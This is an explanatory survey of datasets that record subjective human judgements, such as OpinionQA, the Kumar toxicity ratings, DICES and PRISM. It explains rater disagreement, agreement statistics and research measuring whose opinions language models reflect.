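# Datasets of subjective human judgement for AI alignment and content moderation: OpinionQA, hate speech ratings, DICES, PRISM, the Habermas Machine data and ValuePrism

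## Why some labels have no single right answer

Datasets of subjective human judgement record how people answer questions on which they can reasonably differ, such as whether a comment is hateful, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or which of two replies is better. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use these answers to build content filters and train chatbots. Researchers use them to study how people differ and whose views the finished systems reflect. A rater is a person who answers, an item is the thing being judged, and a label is one rater's answer about one item. Machine learning developers have usually merged the labels for each item into one, which loses information.

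### One comment, five labels

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". "Toxic" is a broad term for comments that the rater considers insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene. The writer of one tweet called their target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic" and said that somebody else, unlike the target, had at least "served". Of the five people who rated it, two chose "very toxic", one "moderately toxic", one "slightly toxic" and one "not at all toxic".

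A developer who needs one label for this tweet will get different results from different methods. Majority vote picks the most common rating, which on the full scale is "very toxic", although only two of the five people chose it. In part of their analysis, Kumar and colleagues count "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, which makes the tweet toxic by three votes to two. If the cut-off is one step higher, the tweet is not toxic, again by three votes to two. The median, which is the middle rating when all five are put in order, is "moderately toxic".

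Majority voting prevents one careless rater from overturning a clear majority. But it also gives the tweet, which only three of five raters called toxic, the same "toxic" label as a death threat that all five condemned. A model trained on the merged labels cannot learn that the two cases differ, and nobody can later find out who the two dissenters were or whether they also dissented on other insults.

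### How labels enter AI systems

A moderation classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a category or a score, such as the probability that readers would find the text toxic. Developers build one by showing a model many labelled comments and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on new comments by counting how often its outputs match those labels. Ground truth is the single answer for each item that a model learns from or is tested against. For the tweet above, the ground truth is the outcome of a vote and a choice of cut-off, although the term suggests something found in the world.

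Some datasets preserve part of the disagreement between raters. In Civil Comments, a large public collection of news-site comments, the toxicity value is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, according to TensorFlow's page for the dataset. A comment that seven out of ten raters called toxic therefore gets 0.7. This value shows how the raters split, but not which raters were on each side.

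One set of labels can affect many later models and studies. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered a free toxicity classifier called Perspective API since 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used its scores to remove text from language models' training data in 29 of them, and used it to evaluate language models in 61. The decisions people made while labelling comments therefore affected both what later models learned from and how well those models appeared to behave.

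Those decisions did not quite match what Jigsaw told users, either. Its public definition of toxicity covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters required only one of these conditions, so a rude remark could be rated toxic even if it was unlikely to make people leave.

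To train a chatbot, developers often show people several replies from a model and ask which is best, or how good each one is. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as steering AI behaviour towards a set of preferences or values, and much of the paper concerns whose preferences those are. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) counts the workers who give this feedback among the people who shape a model's opinions, along with the model's designers and the people who wrote its training text. As in moderation, disagreement can be lost. If 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt replies, a single reward model trained on all 100 raters' choices pushes the chatbot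 towards bluntness for everyone.

A newer practice reduces the human role further by having a model propose the label and a person confirm it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, reports that people in this position tend to accept a plausible suggestion rather than make the effort to disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Individual labels are released separately for each rater instead of being merged. Researchers can use them to compute inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage can overstate how much raters' judgements match, because raters who guess also agree some of the time. If two raters each choose "not toxic" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of comments.

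Kappa statistics correct for this. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa compares three or more. The following example uses the tweet above and three invented comments, all rated by the same five people, with "moderately toxic" as the cut-off.

| Comment | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" | Agreeing pairs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Invented comment A | 5 | 0 | 10 |
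| Invented comment B | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Invented comment C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Five raters form ten pairs. When they split three to two, the three make three agreeing pairs and the two make one, so four pairs in ten agree. Over all four comments 28 pairs in 40 agree, which gives an observed agreement of 0.7. For the chance level, note that half of the 20 labels are "toxic". Two labels drawn at random then match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Fleiss' kappa is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the raters actually covered:

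κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and negative values mean less.

Raters can disagree for different reasons and still produce the same kappa, here 0.4. Two raters called comment C "toxic" and three did not. Somebody may have clicked the wrong button. The instructions may not have settled whether swearing between friends counts, so raters made different assumptions. Or all five may have read carefully, understood the question, and differed about how much rudeness is too much. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies mistakes and unclear instructions as noise, which better study design can reduce, and reserves "signal" for disagreement that arises because raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Distinguishing noise from signal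 in real data takes more than one statistic.

### Own view or written rule

Whether a low kappa is a problem depends on what the raters were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of labelling. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In descriptive labelling, raters give their own view, and the result resembles a very detailed survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written rule and try to set their own view aside.

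Content moderation has uses for both raters' personal opinions and their judgements of whether a post breaks a policy. A discussion site that wants to let each member adjust their own filter needs to know which comments bother which people, so it asks raters what they personally find toxic, and their disagreements are useful information. A social media company that removes posts under a fixed policy needs its model to treat a post the same way no matter who labelled the training examples, so it gives raters the policy and asks whether the post breaks it. Such policies can be long; the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

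Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 raters in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every group judged the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech, roughly abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members because they belong to it.

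| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters who gave their own view agreed almost three-quarters of the time, but their kappa is only 0.20 because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the percentage is an average over pairs of raters, the kappa formula implies a chance agreement of about 67%, which would occur if raters chose one of the two labels roughly four times in five.

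The short definition given to the control group did not improve agreement, and the posts that group disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the descriptive group disagreed about. A dataset whose raters saw little more than a brief definition may therefore record personal opinion, whatever it is called in the documentation. The kappas should not be applied to other material, because Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

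When raters follow a written rule, disagreement means that either they misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. Under descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own judgement, disagreement may be what the study set out to find, so kappa, a measure of agreement, cannot be used to grade the data. Röttger and colleagues class the ratings of Kumar and colleagues as strongly descriptive, and Kirk and colleagues put PRISM in the same category. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that do not choose between the two approaches, because their labels neither show clearly what people believe nor reflect a consistent policy.

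A rule does not end the underlying disagreement, though. Someone still has to decide how the rule should treat hard cases, and the people a majority vote would have overruled may have no part in writing it.

### Disagreement as information

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty argued for keeping disagreement among raters, before modern chatbots existed. They used a task that looks factual, in which raters read medical sentences and said how two terms were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some raters answered that the agents cause the disease, others that the disease is a side effect. Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed.

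Their alternative, crowd truth, records how many raters chose each answer. If all 13 raters choose the same relation, the sentence is clear. If 15 raters scatter over five relations, it is probably vague, and a developer can give it less weight in training. The counts also help catch poor work. After setting aside the vaguest sentences, Aroyo and Welty look for raters who repeatedly disagree with the crowd and do not agree with any other individual rater.

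They distrust detailed instructions, which in their experience raise agreement without raising quality. Their example is a 2002 guideline that told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under it, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as locating her in the capital. Their view is compatible with the kappa of 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues got using detailed rules, because both findings show that rules make raters more consistent. That consistency is useful to a moderation team that needs a particular rule applied, but not to someone studying how people read sentences.

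Aroyo and Welty also hold that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics, but keeping individual annotators' labels does not require accepting this. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more narrowly that a single answer makes sense where people largely agree, as on "Does this image contain a bird?", but often does not for questions like "Is this comment toxic?" She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

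People can disagree even about the labels for photographs of birds. Parrish and colleagues (in *Proceedings of NLPerspectives*, edited by Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2024) had raters in three countries check the labels of photographs that contestants had picked to expose errors in image classifiers. The researchers traced the disagreements to ambiguous pictures, raters' backgrounds and the way the task was defined.

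The workshop, which has run since 2022, belongs to a movement called perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes a weak form, which stops at collecting and analysing individual labels, and a strong form, which also uses them to train or test models. But Munir and colleagues conclude that current practice still treats disagreement mainly as noise. They are committed critics of the single-answer approach and their reading is thematic, so it is better evidence for how the problem arises than for how common it is.

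### What a dataset must contain

Individual labels are more useful if the dataset also identifies which rater gave each one. Suppose the tweet about memes splits five raters three to two, and a second insult splits them the same way. Without rater identifiers, nobody can tell whether the same two people dissented both times. If each person has labelled several items, identifiers also let researchers see raters' habits, such as flagging nearly everything, or flagging slurs but not insults. When the dataset includes background information such as age, politics or past harassment, researchers can check whether people who share a trait label alike.

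Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most labelling tasks use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups of people on any one item.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) brings together six datasets in which judgements vary by rater: OpinionQA, the Kumar ratings, DICES, PRISM, the Habermas Machine data and ValuePrism. All six include rater identifiers, and most include demographics. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is broadly similar.

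These datasets use similar terms for different kinds of questions. DICES raters judge a text, saying whether they perceive a chatbot's reply "to be unsafe overall for any reason", in the wording given by *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers. OpinionQA labels are survey respondents' answers to questions about politics, science or personal life, with no text to judge. ValuePrism differs from the others because GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote its labels and people checked a portion of them. It has no demographic data, and each label is tied to a value, such as honesty, instead of a rater.

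| Dataset | Question asked | Who answers | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | A survey question on politics, science or personal life | US adults on a Pew Research Center survey panel | One of a few listed options |
| Kumar ratings | How toxic is this online comment? | US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Five steps, "not at all" to "extremely toxic" |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Several questions on one comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanises a group | US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Ordered options, which a statistical model combines into one score |
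| DICES | Is the chatbot's reply unsafe, and in what way? | Raters in the US and India | Yes, no or unsure |
| PRISM | How good is this reply to your own message? | People in many countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific | A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1 to 100 |
| Habermas Machine data | How far do you agree with this statement on a public issue? | People in the UK | A seven-point scale of agreement |
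| ValuePrism | Does this value support or oppose the action? | GPT-4, with human checks | Supports, opposes or either |

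## Survey opinions: OpinionQA

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and the answers that thousands of people gave. Santurkar and colleagues built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to compare language models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

### The polls behind the questions

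The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation, ran between April 2017 and July 2021. Each poll has a main theme, such as guns, trust in science, race or privacy, and between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered it.

Santurkar and colleagues changed Pew's wording as little as they could. Where a question referred back to an earlier one, they rewrote it to stand alone. Where Pew asked how much each of several things affects a person's happiness, they wrote a separate question for each, such as money or exercise. They dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

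All 15 polls used Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 adults who regularly take surveys for small payments. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, people cannot volunteer for it, unlike on crowdwork platforms. Pew first recruited members at the end of telephone surveys that dialled random numbers, and about half of the 19,718 people it invited this way agreed to join (Pew Research Center, 2021). Since 2018 it has instead written to a random sample of home addresses, asking the adult with the next birthday in each household to take part. In the years that OpinionQA covers, members answered online, and Pew supplied tablets and data plans to households without internet access.

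Many of the people Pew selects never answer. In a November 2018 survey, 70% of the panel members it approached took part, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who declined at recruitment or later left the panel, was 3.3% (Pew Research Center, 2018). Weighting corrects for part of this. Each member starts with a base weight reflecting their chance of selection, and Pew then adjusts the weights step by step until the sample matches known population figures (Pew Research Center, 2019). If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of the sample, its members' answers count about double. Weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who answer surveys and otherwise similar people who don't.

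An opinion distribution is the share of people who choose each answer to a question. Santurkar and colleagues calculate it for the public by adding up the weights of everyone who chose each option, and for a group such as Democrats by including only its members. The 60 groups come from twelve traits, including age, education, income, religion and party.

### Reading an opinion distribution from a model

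Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues give the model a question with lettered options and record the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.3 to "A", 0.2 to "B" and 0.5 to tokens that are not options, its opinion distribution is 60% A and 40% B.

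Pew's questions usually include "Refused" among the recorded answers. Refusing has no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of the opinion distribution and compare refusal rates separately. Pew's respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. Base models, which are trained only to predict internet text, assigned refusal a probability of between 13% and 21%. The figure for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained further on human feedback, was 2%.

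### The alignment score

A useful score should treat a near miss as better than a wide one. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always answers "not at all", but many standard measures would treat the two as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD). They number the options in order and calculate the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves.

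Take a question with four options, which people choose in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model that always picks the second. Turning the human distribution into the model's means moving 0.4 by one step, 0.2 by one step and 0.1 by two steps:

WD = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

With N options, leaving out refusal, the largest possible distance is N − 1. Dividing by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

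1 − WD / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.73

The alignment score is the mean of this quantity over all questions, and a score of 1 means the two distributions match on every question. Santurkar and colleagues call a model's alignment score with the whole public its representativeness.

Other invented models, compared with the same four proportions, show how the score behaves:

| The model's answers | WD | Score |
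|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the second option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always the fourth option | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Every option equally likely | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that always picks the public's most common answer scores worse than the one that always picks the second most common. The model that spreads its answers evenly scores best, even though doing so requires no knowledge of the public.

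The score also assumes that the options have an order. Santurkar and colleagues move a final option such as "neither good nor bad" to the middle of the scale. But Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, count only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets as clearly ordered. For many of the others, the number of steps between two answers depends partly on how Pew happened to list them.

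### Results for nine early models

Santurkar and colleagues tested how closely nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs matched the public's opinions. Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

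Training on human feedback did not improve the fit. When Santurkar and colleagues repeated the test with the answer options shuffled, the base models scored between 0.80 and 0.81, and OpenAI's feedback-tuned models scored between 0.66 and 0.71. AI21's tuned model stayed at 0.80. Ada, the smallest of the nine models, scored highest.

One reason for the low scores is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden, a level of agreement rarely found even among Democrats. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates but lacked the range of opinion within those groups.

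Base models best matched the opinions of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The tuned models' lean is consistent with the makeup of the workers who supplied feedback for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, but Santurkar and colleagues could not establish that the same kinds of workers had shaped the models they tested. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

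Steerability is how closely a model can match a group's opinions when the prompt names that group. Santurkar and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on 500 contentious questions. One gave the group as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, one gave it in a short biographical answer, and one told the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved modestly closer to the group's opinions, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so they still matched some groups better than others. These figures are generous because, for each question, the researchers counted whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers, a choice that a developer without the survey results could not make.

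### Letter preferences and evenly divided groups

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offer another explanation for these group results. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the models strongly favored particular letters, especially "A", regardless of the answer beside them. When they averaged the results over many different orderings of the options to cancel this out, the base models chose each answer almost equally often. For example, most people in the census data said they had not given birth in the past year, while the base models' answers split about equally between yes and no.

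Tuned models varied more from question to question but were also closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

If a model's answers are nearly even, it will seem to agree most with the groups that are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the Pew polls and found this pattern there as well. People with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most even answers in their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people gave the least even. The base models' apparent agreement with particular groups may therefore largely reflect how evenly those groups are divided. This would also explain how the smallest model could come first.

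The liberal lean of text-davinci-003 is harder to explain by letter and order preferences, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that they could cause it too. In the shuffled version of the original test, text-davinci-003 still scored 0.71 with liberals and only 0.64 with very conservative people, whereas ada scored 0.79 and 0.81. But that test used a single random order per question, which is a weaker correction than averaging over many, so it doesn't rule out their explanation.

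### Letters and written answers

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's most probable answer letter matches its written answer, which is what chatbot users see. It used 414 OpinionQA questions and six tuned models. The two answers differed in up to 66% of cases for Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13% for the largest. Refusals were part of the reason, since the smallest model declined in writing about half the time. The low refusal rates that Santurkar and colleagues had read from the letters may therefore not carry over to what users see.

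The most probable letter also changed easily with the prompt. As a robustness check, Santurkar and colleagues had used a prompt containing a made-up sample question with the answer "C". With that prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply instructed it to start with a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more stable than first-token probabilities when the researchers varied how they presented a question.

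A second objection is that the answer options affect a model's answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and no neutral option. When they did not insist on a choice, all ten models they tested often failed to make one, usually explaining that an AI has no opinions or arguing both sides. The researchers then compared forced choices with longer texts, such as blog posts, in which the model had to take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B mostly agreed with the statement in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the longer texts, and no statement showed the reverse pattern. Replacing "opinion" with "view" or a similar word was also enough to make GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 statements.

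Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people actually use them, trying several wordings, and limiting any claim to the setting tested. They did not run OpinionQA, though they note that it is also multiple choice. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested three small models on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and found that the results changed substantially between multiple choice, agreement scales and free text.

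*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answer options as the only feasible way to collect millions of answers, and cites earlier work in which models leaned in the same political direction across different questionnaires. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly support that finding. Both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt, although their exact positions moved a long way. Multiple-choice tests may therefore be good enough to show which way a model leans, but small differences between alignment scores are not very reliable.

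### Describing a group and answering like one

A model can also report an estimate of how a group would divide, for example "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 25%". *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with the older one, token probabilities, on three sets of questions, one of them from OpinionQA. It measured error by total variation distance, which is the share of probability placed on the wrong options, regardless of how far they are from the right ones. GPT-4's error was 0.23 when it stated percentages and 0.55 with token probabilities, which is worse than the 0.36 produced by giving every option an equal share.

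The older method therefore understated what models know about public opinion. But a model that can describe a group does not necessarily answer as its members would. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of people in particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option to which the model gave the largest percentage was not the one it would have chosen as its answer.

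*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 59 questions from Pew's 2019 poll on economic inequality, one of the 15 polls in OpinionQA. In the first test, models stated the percentage for each answer. In the second, they replied in their own words as if a pollster were interviewing them, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers (lower is better), averaged over the public and six groups.

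| Model | Stated percentages | Simulated interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |

The tuned models were better than base models at describing opinion but much worse at simulating it. Santurkar and colleagues had also found that base models matched the public better than most tuned ones, and this result holds here without lettered answer options. The tuned models gave very similar replies from one interview to the next and made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are. Base models reduced those differences to about 70% of their real size.

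The base models' advantage does not mean they are accurate. Assigning an equal share to every option gives an error of 0.271 on these questions, and the base models had a lower error in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did far better when it stated percentages, although it may have seen some of these published results in its training data. Developers do not release the base versions of their most advanced models, so Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether those models show the same trade-off.

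### A probe, not a target

Santurkar and colleagues intended OpinionQA as a probe to find whose views a model misses, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and one that adapted perfectly to each user's group could deepen political division and trap people in echo chambers. No model can match every group at once, because the groups disagree.

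Researchers have since trained models on the data anyway. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains a small Llama model to match OpinionQA's distributions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happens when one group's opinions outnumber another's in the training material. For political party, they chose 200 questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers differ, then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures ranging from entirely one party's answers to entirely the other's, in steps of 10%.

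The models exaggerated the imbalance. With all five training procedures, a model answering reworded versions of its training questions sided with the larger group more often than that group's share of the examples. On questions outside the training material, the models leaned the same way, though less strongly. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but not the lean. A modest majority among the people supplying training examples can thus become a large majority in the model's answers. Because the experiment represents each party by its most common answer, it cannot show what happens to the range of opinion within a party.

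### Beyond the United States

OpinionQA covers only the United States, and its questions are in English. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey, an academic study of beliefs in many countries. They tested one Anthropic model and used a different similarity measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options.

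By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers more similar to those of people who speak those languages. Asking how someone from a given country would answer did make them more similar to that country's answers, but sometimes the model relied on stereotypes. When asked to answer as a Russian, it assigned a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. About 31% of Russians gave that answer, while 42% said it was acceptable, an answer to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5%.

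*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends these comparisons to Asian opinion surveys and reports three measures of fit instead of one. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland most closely, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh least closely. The usual explanation is that models learn mostly from English-language text.

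Mongolia does not fit that explanation. Liu, Kaneko and Chu ranked 66 countries and regions by their Wasserstein alignment with OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text, and Mongolia came second. Mongolian respondents' answers are spread almost evenly across the options. The researchers do not rule out a real similarity of views, but the score alone cannot show whether the views are similar or the even spread produced the high ranking.

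## Toxic comments and who finds them toxic: the Kumar ratings

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues published toxicity ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, from a pool of 17,280 raters in the United States. Few other datasets offer so many individual labels together with the raters' backgrounds, and researchers still train models on this one. Sorensen and colleagues used a reduced version in 2025, and *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) combines some of the comments with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

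The raters answered a question about toxicity, which is broader than hate speech, though researchers often classify these ratings as hate speech data. For example, swearing at a stranger over a parking space may be toxic without being hate speech.

### Choosing the word, the number of raters and the comments

Kumar and colleagues settled the design with pilot studies. In one, they asked 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", asking 100 people about each word. They kept 225 valid answers and sorted them by theme. Around 60% of the people asked about "toxic" mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on identity, and 19% mentioned profanity. About a tenth mentioned comments that were off topic or not constructive, which nobody mentioned when asked about "hateful". The researchers chose "toxic" because people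 understood it most broadly. But because the word is broad, two people who react to a comment in the same way may rate it differently if only one of them counts swearing as toxic.

The researchers used another pilot to decide how many people should rate each comment. A hundred people rated 200 comments, so that each comment received ten ratings. For each comment, the researchers calculated the share of the ten raters who chose "moderately toxic" or higher, then checked how many ratings it took for the running share to come within 10% of that final share. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five were enough for 78%, after which each extra rating added little. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the final share includes the first five ratings.

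Five ratings may be enough for a fair average but too few to show which kinds of people disagree. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarisation, meaning how far a comment's ratings form separate peaks instead of one. They tried every group of three or more raters within a comment. For many of the Kumar comments, every such group was polarised, so no trait of the raters, recorded or not, could fully explain the split. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough to link polarisation to particular groups reliably.

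Kumar and colleagues also did not sample the comments at random, because most online comments are harmless and a random sample would have needed a very large number of ratings to yield many toxic examples. They selected from a pool of 549,058 comments using Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, which scores each text from 0 to 1. In a further pilot, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments scoring below 0.1, but only about 65% of the time on those between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.7 and 0.8. Kumar and colleagues deliberately favoured the disputed range in the final dataset, where half of the comments score between 0.5 and 0.8 and only 15% score below 0.3.

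Selecting comments with a classifier also carries over the classifier's blind spots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective tends to miss hate that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It gives such comments low scores, and low-scoring comments were less likely to enter the dataset.

### What the raters answered

Raters received $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour. Each survey contained 20 comments without the surrounding conversation, and the same five people rated all 20. Some people took part more than once, and the totals work out at about 31 ratings per person. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that each rater in a sample of 5,002 gave between 20 and 120 ratings.

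Raters said how toxic they personally found each comment on the five-step scale. Anyone who chose "slightly toxic" or higher then ticked the reasons: threat, insult, profanity, attack on identity, sexual harassment or something else. Raters also said whether they would want to see this type of comment and whether it should be allowed online. Both questions had a middle answer, "It depends on the context".

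Before rating the comments, raters gave their views on technology, how often toxic comments are a problem, and who is most responsible for dealing with them. Afterwards they said whether they had ever seen or been the target of similar comments, and answered questions about age, race, gender, education, sexual orientation, religion, politics and parenthood. The raters were not representative of the country's population. For example, 40% were aged 25 to 34 and only 3% were 65 or over.

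Raters did not always want to hide or remove comments they found toxic. They said they would not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least "slightly toxic". When they wanted to hide a comment from themselves, they also wanted it removed for everyone about 70% of the time. But 30% of raters never chose removal, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

Anyone using the data should check the number of ratings per comment. In a sample of 20,000 comments, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found a few with far more than five ratings, including one with 650, which they consider very likely an error.

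### How much the raters disagreed

On 85% of comments, the five ratings were not all the same. This includes the mildest differences, such as four people choosing "not at all toxic" and one choosing "slightly toxic". Kumar and colleagues measure the size of a disagreement by numbering the steps from 0 to 4 and calculating the variance of the five ratings.

Suppose two raters choose "extremely toxic" (4) and three choose "not at all toxic" (0). The mean is 8 / 5 = 1.6, so two ratings lie 2.4 above it and three lie 1.6 below it:

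variance = (2 × 2.4² + 3 × 1.6²) / (5 − 1) = (11.52 + 7.68) / 4 = 4.8

The variance is calculated with a divisor one less than the number of raters, a standard correction when a few ratings are used to estimate the variance in a larger population. Only 0.03% of comments reach the highest variance that five ratings on this scale can produce, and 7.5% have a variance of 3 or more. The median comment has a variance of 0.8, equal to that of four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "moderately toxic".

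When all five raters agreed on a comment, they almost always rated it "not at all toxic". That was the median rating for 53% of comments, and the raters were unanimous on 28% of those. These comments make up nearly all of the 15% on which all five raters agreed.

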